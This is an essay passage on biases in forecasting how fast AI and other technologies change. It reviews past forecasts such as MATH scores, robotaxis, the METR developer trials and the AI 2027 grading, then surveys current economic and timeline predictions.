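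People may also expect too little change because they find it hard to imagine. In a 2013 paper that drew on surveys of more than 19,000 people, Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson found that people of every age reported changing more over the past ten years than they expected to change over the next ten. They called this the end-of-history illusion. In one survey, people would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, but only $80 to see today the band that was their favourite ten years ago. These findings about personal change may not apply to technology, since a faster computer may be easier to imagine than a different self.

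Most people also haven't seen much of the recent progress in AI. In December 2025, Transformer reported that OpenAI was finding better models made little difference to the average ChatGPT user, because existing ones already answered everyday questions well enough. The largest gains were in coding agents, which most people, including journalists and policymakers, never use. This explanation is about AI itself, so it doesn't depend on whether a laboratory result applies to AI. However, Transformer didn't measure what users believe about how fast AI is improving, and programmers who see the gains every day could overestimate progress elsewhere.

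Forecasters also have career reasons to be cautious. In 2000 the economists Harrison Hong, Jeffrey Kubik and Amit Solomon reported that inexperienced stock analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after bold forecasts, and stayed closer to the consensus. An academic or civil servant who wrongly predicts an upheaval may likewise suffer more than one who makes the same mistake as everyone else. But founders raising money and writers seeking readers have an incentive to make bold predictions.

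### Errors in the other direction

Several well-known biases make people expect things to happen faster than they do. One is the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take, even when similar ones have run late. In a 1994 study by Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross, students finishing a thesis predicted that they would take 34 days on average, but they took 56. Even when asked to assume that everything would go badly, they predicted an average of only 49 days. They had imagined the steps ahead and given little thought to how earlier projects had gone. People who imagine AI systems going smoothly from a discovery to a working factory could make the same error.

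The planning fallacy can also make a speed-up look too small, because people underestimate how long the work would have taken humans. Sumner guessed that three engineers would have needed a year to do what AI did for Bun in 11 days. If he underestimated by the same proportion as the students, the engineers would have needed about 20 months, and the speed-up would be 54-fold instead of 33-fold.

Detailed stories can seem more likely than they are. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The combination cannot be more likely than the break alone, but the typical estimates were 0.47% for the combination and 0.14% for the break, an error known as the conjunction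 fallacy.

The case for completing transitions in years rests on four premises. If each has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is only 41%. But multiplying probabilities this way can also produce an estimate that is too low. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave him even odds at each, and arrived at about 2%. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. A candidate who has cleared five hurdles probably has better than even odds at the sixth, and some hurdles may be avoidable.

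People also give too much weight to whatever they are thinking about. In 1998 David Schkade and Kahneman reported a survey of nearly 2,000 students in California and the Midwest. Both groups expected Californians to be happier with their lives, but Californians were no happier. The question made the students think about the weather, which matters less to everyday life than it seems. Similarly, a demonstration of AI writing a program in an hour draws attention to the coding and away from review, testing and release.

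A 2025 trial by METR provides some direct evidence of this kind of error with AI. Experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. They used early 2025 models, but the gap between perceived and measured speed could persist with better ones.

The psychologist Ola Svenson found that people overrate the time they save by going faster when they are already going fast. In a 2008 paper, he asked which of two road improvements would save drivers more time. People preferred raising the average speed from 70 to 110 kilometres an hour over raising it from 30 to 40. On a 100-kilometre journey, the first saves 31 minutes and the second saves 50. Time saved depends on the difference between the inverses of the speeds:

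time saved = work × (1 ÷ old speed − 1 ÷ new speed)

The battery transition included 12 years of thinking, coordination and waiting for people. Doing all of this twice as fast would save six years. Going from ten times to a hundred times as fast would save only about 13 more months, even though it sounds like a much bigger improvement.

### Arguing from bias

A forecaster's bias can make a forecast nearly worthless as evidence, but it gives no reason to believe the opposite. Suppose a biased expert would dismiss a large speed-up 90% of the time if one was coming, and 95% of the time if it wasn't. Someone who thought the chance of a speed-up was 50% should lower it only to 49% after hearing the expert dismiss it.

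A straight line is sometimes a good forecast. *COVID-19, mathematics education, and the evaluation of expert knowledge* compares how well a straight line and an exponential curve fit the daily number of people falling ill in Germany before its lockdown. The straight line accounted for 96% of the variation, and the exponential curve for 42%. People may have begun to avoid each other before the government told them to, so this doesn't prove that the warnings of exponential growth were wrong. But a German who drew a straight line, whether from good judgement or from bias, would have been closer to the figures than one who drew an exponential curve.

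Most exponential growth eventually runs into a limit. Schonger and Sele (2021) note in *Intuition and exponential growth* that logistic (S-shaped) curves may be more suitable for the long run. A logistic curve looks almost exactly like an exponential one at the start, so someone who has overcome exponential growth bias still has to find out where the limit is.

Many people who expect a modest acceleration have also accounted for compounding. Jones and Tonetti's weak-links model includes compound growth throughout, and one of their simulations still ends with the economy growing at only 2.5% a year. Exponential growth bias can't explain that result, so a critic has to dispute the elasticity of substitution or the pace of automation. Similarly, those who think MacAskill and Moorhouse have been misled by a detailed story still have to say which step in the calculation fails.

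Yudkowsky uses the first nuclear reactor to warn against trusting a curve without understanding what produces it. Enrico Fermi's team pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod a little at a time, and after each pull the neutron level rose and then flattened. Someone who had watched only the graph would have expected it to flatten again after the last pull. Fermi understood the reaction, and before that pull he correctly predicted that the level would keep climbing. The warning applies to rising curves as well as flat ones.

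### Checks for a forecaster

Knowing about these biases probably doesn't help much by itself, judging by the failed attempts to explain exponential growth. Changing how people make their estimates looks more promising.

A forecaster can write down an estimate before reading anyone else's, then list reasons it could be wrong. In an experiment published in 2000, Thomas Mussweiler and colleagues asked German car experts to value a used car after hearing a high or low price. The price influenced them less if they first had to think of arguments against it.

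The forecaster next makes an estimate for each stage. Justin Kruger and Matt Evans found in 2004 that people who first listed the parts of a task predicted longer and more realistic completion times. Listing stages also makes it harder to forget the ones that machines don't speed up. To avoid the multiple-stage fallacy, the forecaster should ask how likely each stage is to succeed given that the earlier ones have, and whether the transition could happen by another route.

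For every step, it helps to ask what would change with ten times the staff. Most people have seen what happens when a project gets more workers, so they may judge this better than the effects of AI. A second question, about the same staff working ten times as fast, separates work that can be divided from work that has to happen in order. For a new battery, the answers might be:

| Step | Ten times the staff | The same staff, ten times as fast |
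|---|---|---|
| Reading 10,000 papers on possible materials | Nearly ten times sooner | Ten times sooner |
| Finding out why a cell failed, one clue at a time | A little sooner | Several times sooner |
| Answering a regulator's questions | A little sooner | A little sooner, unless the regulator also speeds up |
| Ageing a cell for a year | No change | No change |

These answers assume that everyone keeps using the same methods, but a better method could replace the step, as when researchers predicted a battery's lifetime from its first 100 charges. A forecaster who expects this should name the method or say that the forecast relies on somebody finding one.

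Growth rates are easier to handle as doubling times, and calculating with a spreadsheet is safer than relying on intuition. It is worth calculating one version in which the trend continues and another in which it slows, and giving a reason for preferring one. The speed-up should be stated in months or years saved as well as in multiples, because a large multiple can mean little time saved.

Finally, the forecaster can compare the total time with how long similar past projects took, including crash programmes and projects that failed. A forecast shorter than all of them could still be right, but the forecaster should identify the step that took people so long and explain why machines would not need as long.

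## How forecasts of speed have turned out

Biases can make estimates of speed too high or too low, so we have to check past forecasts to find out which error is more common. The most useful forecasts come from sets written down in advance, because we can then count the misses in both directions. Famous wrong predictions are weaker evidence because people remember them for being wrong.

### Forecasts that were too slow

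In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of AI scores on four tests. One test, MATH, consists of problems from high-school mathematics competitions, and the best model at the time solved 6.9% of them. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and about 52% by June 2025. Steinhardt found the second figure surprisingly high, but a Google model scored 50.3% in June 2022, after one year rather than the four that the forecasters had expected.

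The forecasts were more accurate on the other three tests. Models beat the forecast by about ten points on a broad exam and by two points on a test of recognising actions in videos. On recognising images altered to mislead them, models scored 66.6%, slightly below the forecast of 70.4%.

A larger set of forecasts comes from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, including experts and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have an answer so far. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated AI's scores on MATH and two other tests. Across the four questions, superforecasters gave the actual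 outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

All four questions depended on how quickly language models improved, so anyone who underestimated that would have missed on all of them. The results are therefore closer to one large surprise than to four. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities gives this combination of results a one-in-32,000 chance, but that calculation assumes the questions were independent.

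METR's November 2026 estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace surprised even people who follow AI closely. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* had already revised an earlier expectation that AI would progress more slowly in 2026 than in 2025.

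The AI Futures Project, a group known for predicting very fast progress, was surprised too. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's figures that AI is now progressing about 1.7 times as fast as it used to. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this was less than 4% under the most aggressive version of their model.

But this outcome is also an estimate. METR would not be surprised if the overall pace were only 1.3 times the old one. If AI caused 80% of that increase, it would have multiplied the pace by about 1.24, and Greenblatt would have been right.

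### Forecasts that were too fast

In 1958 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965 Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do "any work a man can do", but in 1985 they still couldn't.

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Nine years later, American hospitals offered a record number of training places in diagnostic radiology. Hinton has since said that he meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. Software can now read some kinds of scan very well, but radiologists also talk to patients and colleagues, and hospitals need someone to take responsibility for the diagnosis.

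Car makers made similar mistakes. Ford announced in 2016 that it would have driverless cars in commercial service by 2021, but it closed its driverless-car venture in 2022. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but in 2020 it had none. Google's sister company Waymo did open a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and has since expanded to other cities one at a time.

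Participants in the 2022 tournament overestimated progress in green technology, although they had no motive like Musk's to sell cars or Ford's to impress investors. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 32 times as much, and experts 60 times as much.

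### How *AI 2027* compares with events

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes AI taking over coding and then AI research during 2027, and becoming far more capable than people. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, considered 2027 the single most likely year for an intelligence explosion, but his median estimate had already moved to 2028. Events running a little behind the scenario would therefore roughly match his expectations.

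AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the group's predictions for 2025 with what happened, and puts progress on the measurable ones at about 65% of the predicted pace. Progress was slower than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real software bugs. In the AI 2027 scenario, the best score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.

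The overall grade of 65% is an average across categories. The group averaged this way because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Counting every prediction equally gives 75%. The grade for task lengths depends on which forecast is used. Progress was slightly faster than a central path from the group's 2025 model, but only 66% as fast as the path in a graph it had published, which contained an error.

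In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the grade to between 70% and 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and Kokotajlo used 75% in his own forecasts. The grade rose partly because they dropped older predictions, including those about test scores in mid-2025, such as the incorrect one for SWE-bench. They also found that one of the scenario's political predictions had failed, because China's government did not appear to have merged the country's AI projects.

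In August, Lifland and colleagues rated AI's effect on software research far behind the other measures. In November, they put a closely related measure, the acceleration caused by AI, five months ahead of the scenario. This single measure doesn't replace the overall grade, but such a large change in three months suggests that nobody had been measuring this effect well.

### METR's trial with developers

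People can also misjudge the effect of tools they are already using, as in METR's 2025 trial. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks from software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task.

The developers expected AI to cut the time per task by 24%, so a task that would take 100 minutes without AI would take 76 with it. They later estimated that such a task had taken 80 minutes with AI, but it had taken 119. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

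With only 16 developers, the true slowdown could plausibly have been anywhere from 2% to 39%. These developers also knew their code very well, so they had less to gain from help than a newcomer would.

METR repeated the trial with newer tools. Its *Progress Report* (February 2026) concludes that recent models do speed developers up, but that this kind of trial no longer measures the effect reliably. Some developers refused to take part, or left out certain tasks, because they expected AI to speed up that work, so the trial lost many of the tasks on which AI helps most. Lifland and colleagues give the trial's raw result as a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR considers too low.

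Many developers now also run several agents at once, which makes time per task a misleading measure of productivity. A developer might finish one task an hour alone, or three tasks in two hours by running agents side by side. Each task then takes twice as long, but the developer gets 1.5 times as much done per hour.

The developers forecast a time saving of 24%, which is a speed-up of 1.3 times and slightly above the top of METR's new range. Their forecast was badly wrong for early 2025 but might have been about right a year later.

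### Test scores and effects on the world

| Question | Forecast made | Forecast | Outcome | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score, June 2022 | 2021 | 12.7% | 50.3% | Too slow |
| Score on misleading images, June 2022 | 2021 | 70.4% | 66.6% | Too fast |
| Gold level at the mathematics olympiad by 2025 | 2022 | 2.3% or 8.6% chance | Reached in July 2025 | Too slow |
| Cost of green hydrogen, 2024 | 2022 | $3.50 or $4.50 per kg | $7.50 | Too fast |
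| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Too fast |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, late 2025 | 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly too slow |
| Developers' time per task with AI | 2025 | 24% less | 19% more | Too fast |
| AI makes AI progress at least 1.7 times as fast, November 2026 | 2026 | Under 4% chance | About 1.7 times at Anthropic | Too slow, if METR is right |
| Machines can do any human work | 1965 | By 1985 | Not by 1985 | Too fast |
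| AI does better than radiologists | 2016 | In 5 years, perhaps 10 | Record number of training places in 2025 | Too fast |
| A million Tesla robotaxis | 2019 | In 2020 | None in 2020 | Too fast |

People clearly do not underestimate the speed of change as a rule. A more modest theory is that they underestimate how quickly AI's test scores rise but overestimate how soon this changes anything outside the tests. The mathematics results, the case of the radiologists and METR's first trial all fit this theory. So does the gap Naam found between test results and real research at OpenAI, which he attributes to real work being messier than tests.

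But several cases contradict the theory. *AI 2027* overestimated performance on a coding test and slightly underestimated revenue, a real-world effect. Forecasters in a separate survey made the same two errors. According to the AI Futures Project, they expected a SWE-bench score of 88% by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81%, and they predicted only about half of the leading AI companies' combined revenue. If METR is right about Anthropic, people also underestimated AI's effect on real research.

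Forecasters may also have learned from their mistakes. Those who badly underestimated scores on MATH made their forecasts in 2021 and 2022, while those who overestimated scores on SWE-bench made theirs after several years of surprisingly fast progress.

Dividing the cases by what the outcome required fits slightly better. Forecasts were mostly too fast when it required building things or convincing cautious institutions, as with hydrogen plants, robotaxis and radiology departments. They were more often too slow when everything could happen on computers. This would also explain the revenue figures, because customers can buy an AI subscription in a minute. SWE-bench and METR's first trial are still exceptions. With only 11 cases, several of them famous failures, many rules would fit about as well.

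In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did worse than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned rare events or things that change slowly, which favours such rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, but it still did not beat extending the trend.

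Accuracy on these short-term questions was also almost uncorrelated with people's views on long-term risks, so we can't use a good record so far to decide whose long-term forecasts to trust.

### What forecasters expect now

The most detailed forecasts of AI's effect on growth come from Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They described three levels of AI ability that the world might reach by 2030:

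- **Slow progress:** AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day.
- **Moderate progress:** AI can do almost all programming jobs that take five days, and automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells.
- **Rapid progress:** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and shortens research that takes years to months or even days.

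Economists gave these a probability of 39%, 47% and 14%, respectively. The table shows the median forecasts of yearly growth in the American economy.

| Group | All things considered, 2025–29 | Rapid progress, 2025–29 | All things considered, 2045–49 | Rapid progress, 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
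| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

In the investment newsletter *How fast is AI going to develop?*, Klement summarises the expected effects as essentially no extra growth under slow progress and an extra 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points under moderate progress.

Even if machines could do years of research in months, the median economist expected growth of only 3.5% a year two decades later. At that rate the economy would double in 20 years, rather than the 28 it would take at 2.5%. The economists were far from certain, with a median range of 1% to 7% for this case.

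The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, lists their reasons. The main one was that earlier technologies such as electricity took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. The respondents who forecast the fastest growth expected scientific breakthroughs to outweigh these factors.

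Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagree about long-run growth mainly because they disagree about what very capable AI would do to the economy, not about how soon it will exist. If so, evidence of faster progress at Anthropic won't settle the argument. One weakness of the survey is that only 121 of the 4,866 experts contacted were in the final sample. It also ended before METR's November assessment.

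In 2022 the research project AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely technological progress worldwide would be to speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, once machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was a 20% chance within two years of that point and an 80% chance within 30.

Technology can improve without the economy growing at the same rate, so these researchers and the economists could both be right. But the answers in such surveys depend heavily on how the questions are worded. In AI Impacts' next survey, the median forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task was 2047. The median for when machines could fully automate every occupation was 2116, though the two should happen at about the same time.

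The International AI Safety Report 2026 describes a small pilot study in which AI experts and superforecasters estimated how likely AI was to make six years' worth of progress in two before the end of the decade. The median estimate was about 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. Such progress would be a threefold speed-up, the top of the range that METR now considers plausible for Anthropic.

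The AI Futures Project's forecasts are the most aggressive, and they change quickly. One of its methods starts from the coding uplift *u*, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers. It assumes that the gain, *u* − 1, doubles at regular intervals of *d* months. The uplift after *t* months is then

*u* = 1 + (*u*₀ − 1) × 2^(*t* ÷ *d*)

In August, Kokotajlo put the current uplift, *u*₀, at 2 and the time the gain takes to double, *d*, at five months. He guessed that at an uplift of 20, a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. Reaching 20 would take 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. It would take 33 months if the current uplift were only 1.2, the top of METR's raw range, or 15 months with an uplift of 2 and a gain that doubled every three and a half months.

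In August, using this and other methods, Kokotajlo gave a median date of November 2027 for this milestone, Halstead gave January 2029 and Lifland gave January 2030. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had reported in April that Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, after the group moved its dates later during 2025.

By November, all of them thought that, without a deliberate slowdown, AI would probably reach a harder milestone in 2027. It would do AI research so well that a company would rather have it than the best human researchers. Lifland's expected date had moved more than two years earlier within three months. METR's assessment was the largest single reason. The group hasn't worked out why its earlier model was so far off, so the new dates could easily move again. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi thinks the group was right to shorten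 its forecasts, but he puts the chance of reaching the milestone in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are now overreacting.
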